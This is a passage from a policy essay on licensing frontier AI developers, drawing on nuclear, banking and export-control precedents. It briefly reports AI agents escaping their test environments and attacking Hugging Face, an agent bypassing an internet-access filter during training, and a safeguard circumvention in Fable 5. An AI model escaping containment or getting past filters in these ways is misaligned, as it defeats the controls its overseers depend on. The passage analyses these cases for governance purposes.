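| Incident reports | Tell the regulator about escapes, thefts and harm by a fixed deadline | American nuclear rules, SB 53, the EU code |
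| Audits | Pay for an independent audit every year | SB 315, company accounts |
| Resident evaluators | Give outside staff permanent access to its offices and systems | American reactors and large banks |
| Fit managers | Name the responsible managers, whom the regulator must approve | British banking |
| Financial cover | Hold insurance or similar security | Nuclear liability treaties |
| Ownership | Report changes quickly and obtain consent before control passes | American reactor licences |

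The treaty needs a deadline for the last condition. ARI proposes that developers file quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report material changes within four business days. American listed companies already have four business days to disclose most major events, so the same period would suit a change of ownership.

### Safety cases before large training runs

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe in particular circumstances. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s. An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988, and the inquiry found that checking platforms against detailed rules was not enough. Operators now have to identify their own hazards and persuade the regulator that they control them.

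Aster Labs would submit a safety case before any training run above a size stated in its licence. It would describe what the model might be able to do, how the company would contain the model during tests, when the company would pause training for tests, and which results would make it stop training. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, similarly wanted licences to depend on tests at regular intervals during training, before release and afterwards.

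Developers also change their plans during a run. American reactor operators may alter a plant without the regulator's prior approval if the change does not raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. A similar rule would let Aster Labs fix a software fault mid-run without approval, but not double the run's size.

A developer can rely less on immature tests of its model by arguing that the model could not do much damage even if it tried, because the test machines have no route to the internet and staff can cut the power. Engineers can check such a claim fairly well. But OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments in July, and the argument weakens as models get better at finding security holes. At some point the developer would have to rely on the tests of the model itself.

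The treaty must also define an acceptable level of risk. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers. The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 billion, so a developer that could show $200 billion in expected benefits would pass. American nuclear law is stricter. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the nuclear regulator may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection of the public requires. Licences should follow the nuclear rule, at least for disasters as large as the one in this example.

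Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a long flying record was safe. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about its next training run after several had gone well.

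### Security of weights and secrets

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum level of protection. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. He thinks Congress could require the companies to prevent such theft before they train more powerful models. That would in effect be a licence condition, and he expects it to win more Republican votes than most AI rules. It might need those votes, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

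A licence could cap the rate of outgoing data, and inspectors could check compliance. If the machines holding an internal model can send out no more than one megabyte a second in total, a thief needs almost 12 days to copy a terabyte, which gives the developer time to notice. The cap is much less useful for a popular public service, which has to send large amounts of data to its customers all day.

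Trade secrets are harder to track than model weights because a researcher can remember a training method. A regulator can reasonably ask only that the developer limit who knows the method, vet those people and investigate leaks.

### Existing duties and promises

Several laws and promises already cover parts of this list. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page document, on 29 September 2026. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for permanent evaluators inside frontier companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting them, according to Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Companies sign the safety chapter of the EU code, the AI Act's code of practice, to show that they comply with the Act.

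| Rule or promise | Outside check | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | None required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the Commission | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
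| White House Accord | Auditor chosen by the company | None | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Evaluators inside the company | None | None |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois penalties and notes that only the state's attorney general can pursue them. They are tiny for companies of this size. From January to September 2026, Anthropic took in roughly $3 million every 36 minutes. Three per cent of its revenue for those nine months is about a billion dollars. The AI Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no American state law does.

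The EU code's reach depends on who signs it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused (Mowshowitz, *The Week in AI Governance*, 2025). The AI Act still binds Meta, which has to show its compliance in some other way.

### Incident reports

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the theft of a frontier model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a developer's best model, and the developer would not have to report the theft to California until it led to death or injury.

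The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so far as is known. It might still have required a report under another part of the definition. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which could be argued either way. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any unauthorized access to weights or loss of control would count.

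European law has had a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of harm from AI systems, so a breach that causes no physical damage can fall outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but a court might not accept guidelines that go further than the statute.

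A reporting deadline usually starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then the victim had already made the attack public. To keep developers from gaining time by investigating slowly, the licence could also require them to report any unexplained outgoing traffic from a test. American reactor operators must report within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours for many lesser events. They can meet these deadlines because the first report needs only the basic facts, and the analysis can follow weeks later.

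### Audits and who pays for them

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden. Large developers there must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. Both requirements take effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature removed the requirement.

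An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a developer with lax rules can pass easily. The developer can also rewrite the rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments over the past two years. Under a licence, the regulator would have to approve the framework and any change that loosened it.

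Most schemes also have the developer choose and pay the auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* likens this to the arrangement at credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its auditor from holding any financial interest in each other. It would also make the verifiers of the largest developers obtain their own licences, which they would lose if models they had approved turned out not to be adequately safe. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, which gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

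A treaty could go further and let the regulator assign the auditor and bill the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include both Bengio and Ball, propose four assurance levels for frontier audits. The lowest is a time-limited examination of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Ordinary audits could start near the lowest level. Governments that distrust each other would want the highest, but nobody can provide it yet.

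### The White House Accord

Each company that signed the Accord was to have four layers of control. Internal controls would monitor models during training and use, particularly for help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks and for unintended hacking. A separate internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent committee of the board would read the reports and make sure managers fixed any problems.

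A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, examined the Accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official's team negotiated security agreements with companies that by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord says "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove that a company broke a commitment worded that way. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly about standards.

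The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagrees and calls the companies' commitments explicit and clear. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, could punish a signatory that broke them. The former official has the better argument. A deception case normally needs a misleading claim, and a belief about what companies should do is barely a claim. The FTC would have a much stronger case if a company later falsely announced that a named auditor had approved its controls.

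The Accord's structure is better than its wording. National Law Review observes that banks and listed companies have long used the same sequence of management controls, internal testing, outside testing and board oversight. But the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require audit reports to be published or sent to the government. A licence could fix most of these gaps in one sentence, for example: "The licensee shall have an auditor approved by the regulator test its controls every year, and shall send the full report to the regulator within 30 days."

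The signatories end the document by suggesting that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A federal task force on AI is due to report around the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its starting point is unpromising for licensing because Trump's June executive order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out.

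### Evaluators inside the company

A resident evaluator can attend the meeting where managers decide to skip a test, which an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Each site normally has at least two, who may stay no longer than seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The operator cannot choose or remove them, and the NRC publishes their findings.

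The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would depend on the companies' goodwill. A company that disliked a report could end the arrangement or keep the evaluators away from its most sensitive project. Amodei has asked for a law that would require permanent evaluators of this kind at every American frontier company. Under a licence, the evaluators would work for the regulator or a body it paid, and shutting them out would be a breach of the licence.

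*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would put teams of federal examiners inside the companies with full access to models and facilities. They would deal only with national security, not business decisions or the content of models' answers. The proposal does not explain what an examiner who found a dangerous training run in progress could do. A licence should let resident evaluators order a pause of, say, 48 hours on their own authority, and leave longer pauses to the regulator's head office.

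On-site supervision of large American banks has shown the limits of this approach. JPMorgan lost about six billion dollars on derivatives trades in 2012, even though some 65 examiners from its main federal regulator were working inside the bank. Evaluators at an AI developer would see only what they know to ask for, and the developer's staff will usually know more than they do.

Enforcing licence conditions also costs money. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* considers the 15 million dollar budget of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, too small to assess models systematically. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends roughly a billion dollars a year and recovers most of it from the companies it regulates. If eight licensed developers shared the cost of a regulator with a budget of 200 million dollars, each would pay 25 million, or about five hours of Anthropic's revenue.

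### Managers and money

Since 2016 Britain has required banks to get regulators' approval for their senior managers and to state in writing what each one is responsible for. The regulators can then punish the individual as well as the bank. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, more than 640,000 pounds for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague.

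An AI licence would need only a few such posts, including the person who can stop a training run, the head of security and the person who signs incident reports. SB 53 already prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. The licence could make one named manager responsible for that channel.

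Licensed developers would have to carry insurance, as nuclear operators do, but insurers may not sell enough of it. American nuclear operators solve this with a shared pool. Each buys 500 million dollars of insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, which brings the total cover to about 16 billion dollars. To match that, eight AI developers would each have to promise two billion. A pool would give each developer a reason to worry about the others' carelessness, much as American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

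### The enforcement ladder

Regulators usually start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if a company does not improve. Suppose inspectors find that Aster Labs tested an agent on machines connected to the internet, although the company had promised in its safety case that the machines would be offline.

| Step | What the regulator does | What Aster Labs can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Describes the breach and sets a date for fixing it | Everything |
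| Fine | Charges more for repeated or concealed breaches | Everything |
| Restriction | Bans one activity, such as testing agents | Other training, and all services |
| Suspension of training | Stops current runs and forbids new ones | Run its released models |
| Suspension of service | Orders named models offline | Store and protect its models |
| Revocation | Ends the licence | Only what the regulator orders for safe closure |

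Suspending training can cost a developer more than a fine. If Aster Labs spends 60% of its 700 million dollar research budget on computing, its chips cost about 1.15 million dollars a day, and a 30-day suspension would waste about 35 million dollars. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers. If the licence covered only training, sanctions could also go no further than the fourth step, so the treaty would have to make running a covered model depend on the licence too.

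Without intermediate measures, a government may do nothing or far too much. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took both models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. When the danger lies in a released model, the regulator could instead order the developer to disable one capability, limit it to vetted customers, or restore the previous version. Most users would hardly notice the rollback.

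The regulator must also be free to skip enforcement steps. A hidden training run or an ongoing theft of weights should lead straight to suspension rather than a notice with a 30-day deadline.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

The NRC can issue notices of violation, fine operators, and order them to change, suspend or end their operations. It has used nearly all of these powers against large plants, though it appears never to have revoked a power reactor's operating licence as a punishment.

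On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A week later it ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut the plant down. There had been no accident. The NRC issued the order because staff had at times slept or neglected their duties over at least five months. It had inspectors based at the plant, but learned of the problem from a tip-off.

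The company kept its licence. In 1988 the NRC fined it 1.25 million dollars, fined more than 30 operators individually, and waited while the company replaced managers and retrained the control room staff. Its president and chairman left that year. The first reactor restarted in April 1989, after two years without selling power, which cost the company far more than the fine.

The NRC hesitated to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In August 2001 it warned operators of similar reactors about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and asked for inspections by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February 2002. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through about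 16 centimetres of steel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. Two years earlier, at least one inspector based at the plant had seen a report of acid deposits on the lid. The plant stayed shut until 2004. The NRC fined the company 5.45 million dollars, the largest fine it had imposed up to that time, and FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later paid 28 million more to settle a criminal case over false statements to the regulator.

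An AI regulator would probably feel the same pressure more strongly, because a developer loses ground to its rivals every week it is not training. The treaty could relieve some of this pressure by requiring fairly little evidence for a short suspension. If the NRC had needed only to show an unresolved doubt about the lid, and the order had lapsed automatically after a clean inspection, its staff would have had less reason to bargain. FirstEnergy's false statements also suggest that lying to the regulator should carry a heavier penalty than the breach it conceals.

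### Grounds for revocation

A short published list should set out the grounds for revocation. For developers, these might be a concealed training run, deliberate false statements, a transfer of weights without consent, persistent refusal to admit evaluators, and a serious breach repeated after a suspension. The FRONTIER Act would revoke verifiers' licences if advances in technology made their methods obsolete, a ground worth borrowing for developers. Such advances could also make a developer's safety case out of date, but since the developer would not be at fault, it would be fairer to suspend its licence until it wrote a new one.

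Even with clear grounds, a regulator would hesitate to revoke the licence of a company like OpenAI, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week and businesses have built the company's models into their own products. American prosecutors saw how much harm a severe penalty can do to others when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing an investigation of Enron. Tens of thousands of people had to find other work, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since often preferred settlements with large firms, so the threat of the harshest penalty has become less credible.

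Bank regulators can take a failed bank from its owners without cutting off its customers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, American regulators moved its deposits to a temporary bank under their control, and customers could reach their money on Monday. An AI regulator could likewise remove the owners from control and appoint an administrator to run the released models. The administrator would need the developer's engineers, because a model's safeguards need daily maintenance, and would have to promise them pay and future employment.

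A punished developer's staff may leave rather than wait. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the company's employees, and within days more than 700 of about 770 had threatened to accept. A rival with its own licence could hire a punished developer's researchers in the same way, which may be harmless if the rival is careful. The successor test proposed earlier would not apply to an unlicensed rival that hired the staff but took no weights or code.

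### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Suspending training is a much more realistic threat, because OpenAI has already suspended some of its own. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it had paused, for two weeks, a type of training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. ChatGPT stayed online, and OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

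The second pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

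The pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop training without switching off its service. They are weaker evidence about how a regulator's order to stop would work, because OpenAI chose the dates, defined what counted as training and decided when it was safe to resume, and no outsider had the power to check. Its September announcement also covered running models with tools, so the pause did not completely separate training from service. A regulator would have to specify, for example, whether a suspended developer could keep refining a released model to block a new jailbreak. It should probably allow that and ask for a log of each change.

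A voluntary pause is also cheaper than an order. OpenAI could end it if a competitor pulled ahead, while a suspended developer could not.

### Custody of the weights

A reactor still contains fuel after its licence is revoked, so American law allows the NRC to take back the former licensee's nuclear material. If the public needs the plant's output, the NRC may also have the plant run for a time, with fair compensation to the owner. The treaty would need an equivalent rule for model weights, which can remain usable for years after the licence ends.

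ControlAI's plan allows a model's weights to be deleted. Deletion is final, but it destroys evidence that investigators may need and makes an appeal nearly pointless. It also removes only the copies that the regulator knows about, and a large developer keeps copies in many data centres, including those of its cloud partners. If the regulator took the weights instead, it would become an obvious target for spies, and its government might be tempted to use the model. Selling the model to another licensed developer would keep it useful but would strengthen a rival.

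Encrypted storage with a divided key seems the best default. A regulator can use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 to split the key into five shares, so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. The key is one point on a curve that any three of its points determine, and each holder receives a different point.

In the Aster case, the shares could go to Aster Labs, the Canadian regulator, a Canadian court, a regulator in another member state and the treaty's international body. If the Canadian government controlled only the regulator, it would need two other holders to agree before it could open the model for its army. Aster Labs could not quietly resume training either. Before sealing the weights, inspectors would have to use the log of copies to find and erase all the others, but they could do nothing about weights that Aster had already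 published.

### The licensee's appeal

A regulator must be able to stop a dangerous training run before a court hears the case, and the company must be able to challenge the order in court soon afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if safety requires it or the violation was wilful. The operator can request a hearing, and can separately ask for the immediate effect to be lifted on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Once the NRC's own procedure is finished, the operator can go to a federal appeals court.

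The American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June had nothing like this. Officials lifted both within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard such presidential regulation as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A company that has to negotiate to have restrictions lifted may also agree to things that no statute requires.

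The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that the government should defend any shutdown of a model before a judge, and should act only above a clear threshold of harm. It cites Anthropic's draft bill, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Review by a judge is a good idea, but the threshold works less well for a licence, because most licence conditions exist to prevent that harm and a breach may come long before it. For example, a regulator that had to foresee 50 deaths could not have closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

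The standard of proof could rise with the severity of the order. Canada's regulator might suspend Aster Labs' training for 14 days on reasonable evidence of a breach, with a hearing within a week. For a longer suspension, the regulator would have to prove the breach. To revoke the licence, it would also have to prove one of the listed grounds and explain why a less severe measure would not be enough. Aster would bear the burden of proof when it asked to resume training, because it would be presenting a new safety case. Some of the evidence would be secret, so the judge would need a security clearance and access to independent technical advisers.

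Revocation would normally take effect only after the appeal. Until then, training would be suspended and the weights kept under guard. If a court took a year and then ruled for Aster Labs, the company would get back its licence and the use of its model, but by then many of its researchers would be working elsewhere.

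## When researchers change employers or countries

While Aster Labs appeals against the loss of its licence, its researchers can resign and work for someone else. The licence binds the company but not its former staff. If a developer's ability to build frontier models depends mostly on what its employees know, a rule on organizations becomes less effective each time an employee leaves.

### What leaves with a researcher

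A researcher who resigns from Aster Labs must leave behind the weights, the training code, the data and the chips. If she copies files before leaving, she can be punished under existing law. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 after downloading about 14,000 files, and Uber bought his new company. Uber settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

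A researcher who changes employers or countries can lawfully take her general skills with her, including a sense of which experiments are worth running and how to rescue a failing training run. Her former employer's unpublished methods are legally secret, but she can't forget them, and the employer will rarely be able to prove that she used one.

People with this kind of knowledge can rebuild a lot quickly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with three long-standing colleagues. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reported that the team wrote its own version control, distributed file system and job scheduler in its first days. By 2 December the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion in seed funding, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.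 Alphabet, Google's parent company, was among the investors.

The value of unpublished methods can be roughly expressed in compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. If a departing researcher knows methods that everyone else will work out a year from now, her new employer needs about a third of the compute. A model that would take a competitor 10^26 FLOP would take the new employer about 3.3 × 10^25, below the threshold in the American state laws. The advantage shrinks as the methods spread, so a regulator's measures on departing researchers matter most in the first year or two after they leave.

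### How long founders take to reach the frontier

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and most of them left around the end of 2020. They started the company in early 2021 and raised $124 million that May. By summer 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, they had trained a first version of Claude but did not release it. Claude went on sale in March 2023, on the same day as OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. Anthropic matched GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, a little over three years after its founding.

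Elon Musk's xAI was faster, taking just under two years to reach the frontier. It was incorporated in March 2023 with founders from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and reached the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025. It raised about 12 billion dollars in 2024 and built a data centre with 100,000 chips.

A spending trigger would have applied to xAI in 2024, well before Grok 3. A billion-dollar trigger could not have applied to Anthropic when it trained the first Claude, because the company had raised only about 700 million dollars in total by the end of 2022. Frontier models have become much more expensive to develop since then, so it is harder for a new company to build one without reaching the trigger.

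More people are now trying to start their own AI laboratories. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that together raised 23 billion dollars over two years. They raised about 790 million dollars each on average, so few could spend a billion in a single year. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. 聯合新聞網's *AI人才掀出走創業潮！Meta、Google、OpenAI前員工狂吸創投資金* reports that David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised 1.1 billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence within months of founding it. Another start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, reassembled the core of the DeepMind team behind AlphaChip, a system for designing chips.

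Researchers who found companies are not representative of everyone who leaves a laboratory, and Anthropic and xAI are the successful cases. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025, raised about two billion dollars within five months, and nearly two-thirds of its team came from OpenAI, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati's AI start-up* (2025). By January 2026 it had released one product, and three of its leading figures had left for Meta or OpenAI, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* Researchers who return to a large laboratory rejoin an organization that would hold a licence.

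### Hiring the team and licensing the model

Large companies have obtained a start-up's researchers without buying the start-up. They hire the founders and best staff, and pay the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The investors get their money back, and the start-up continues to exist in name.

| Deal | Date | Reported price | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff |
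| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some 40 others |

Character.AI's founders had left Google in 2021, so Google paid partly to rehire its former researchers. One of them, Noam Shazeer, became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models.

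These deals avoid most of the reviews that a merger would trigger, but competition authorities have begun to treat some of them as mergers. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger it could review, and then cleared the deal. Germany's cartel office also considered it a merger, but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. An AI regulator could do the same, and the successor test would already count a licence to use unpublished weights as a transfer of assets.

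The buyer in such a deal will usually have its own developer licence, so the company left behind is more of a worry. If Aster Labs lost its head of security and most of its researchers to Microsoft, it would still hold its licence and its weights, but it might have nobody competent left to guard them. The licensing state should review a developer's licence whenever it loses, say, a third of its research staff within three months.

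### Where the researchers come from

American laboratories depend heavily on people from abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the think tank MacroPolo for the claim that more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers in the United States trained elsewhere. MacroPolo's tracker records where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took their first degree. Among those working at American institutions, 31% had taken that degree in the United States in the 2019 data, which fits the claim. In the 2022 data, 37% had taken it in the United States and 38% in China, so about 63% had taken it abroad. Many of them then took doctorates in America, so saying they trained elsewhere somewhat overstates the point.

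China has tried to keep its researchers at home. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some of its staff. These reports rest on unnamed sources, but Beijing later stopped the founders of Manus from leaving the country, which shows that it is willing to impose restrictions at least as strict as those reported.

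In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, over suspected Communist ties. Officials then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his secrets would go out of date. The delay may have made his secrets less useful, but he lost little of his skill, and after returning to China in 1955 he led its missile programme.

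Treaty drafters should not copy either government. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, and allows governments to restrict it only by law and only when necessary for national security or a similar aim. A standing travel ban on thousands of researchers, most of whom have never handled anything dangerous, would be hard to justify under that standard.

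### The order that switched off Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government imposed a rule based on people's nationality, and it affected far more people than it was aimed at. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

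The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says a lack of identity checks turned a targeted order into an 18-day shutdown.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), on 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models,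 including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers at American laboratories access to their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff there are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom American export rules don't count as foreign persons. Still, the order plainly covered people who had helped build the models, and they were among the first to be exempted.

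The legal basis was also thin. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June.

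A treaty rule on staff would avoid the worst of these problems, because an employer knows its staff's nationalities, while Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users it could not identify. But nationality is a poor guide to danger, whether for staff or for customers. The June order applied in full to a Canadian who stayed in her job in San Francisco, but it would not have prohibited an American engineer from taking Anthropic's methods to an unlicensed laboratory.

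### Licences for individuals

American reactor operators need a personal licence as well as a licensed employer. The NRC tests them in writing and at the controls, and their plant must keep retraining them. The licence lasts six years, covers one named facility, and ends when the operator leaves that employer, so an operator who moves to another plant must qualify again there. This system works because nobody can operate a reactor without entering a licensed control room.

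A licence for everyone who does AI research would be impossible to enforce, because a researcher needs only a laptop and some rented chips. It would also let governments end a critic's career. A narrower licence could cover only the person in charge of a large training run. Data centre operators would ask for that person's name and licence number, along with the developer's, before starting any run above 10^25 FLOP.

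Regulating individuals would be most useful after misconduct. If a manager hid a training run at Aster Labs, the regulator could bar her from directing runs anywhere in the treaty area, much as financial regulators bar individual brokers. She could still do research, teach or write code under someone else's direction. Such a ban, imposed for a proven offence and open to appeal, interferes much less with the freedom to work than requiring every researcher to get a licence in advance.

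### Notice of key departures

The NRC also requires a plant to report within 30 days when a licensed operator leaves. Aster Labs could have a similar duty for perhaps 20 named people, including its security chief and those who lead its training runs. They would not need permission to resign, but if 12 of them left in one month, the regulator would learn of it from the reports. Otherwise, it might find out only when a new company announced its funding.

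A regulator could also invite departing researchers to an interview, since they often know more than the inspectors and have less to lose by talking. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of competition between developers. Contracts must not stop such people from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company, and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused.

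Notice is cheap and interferes little with anyone's freedom, apart from some loss of privacy. On its own it also prevents nothing.

### Controls on sharing knowledge

Governments already restrict what people may tell one another about some technologies. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen in its California office, export law treats this as an export to that person's country. The company needs a licence for this "deemed export" if it would need one to send the technology there. The rule exempts permanent residents, published information, and basic research that a university intends to publish.

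People have gone to prison for breaking similar rules on military technology. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work on an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence.

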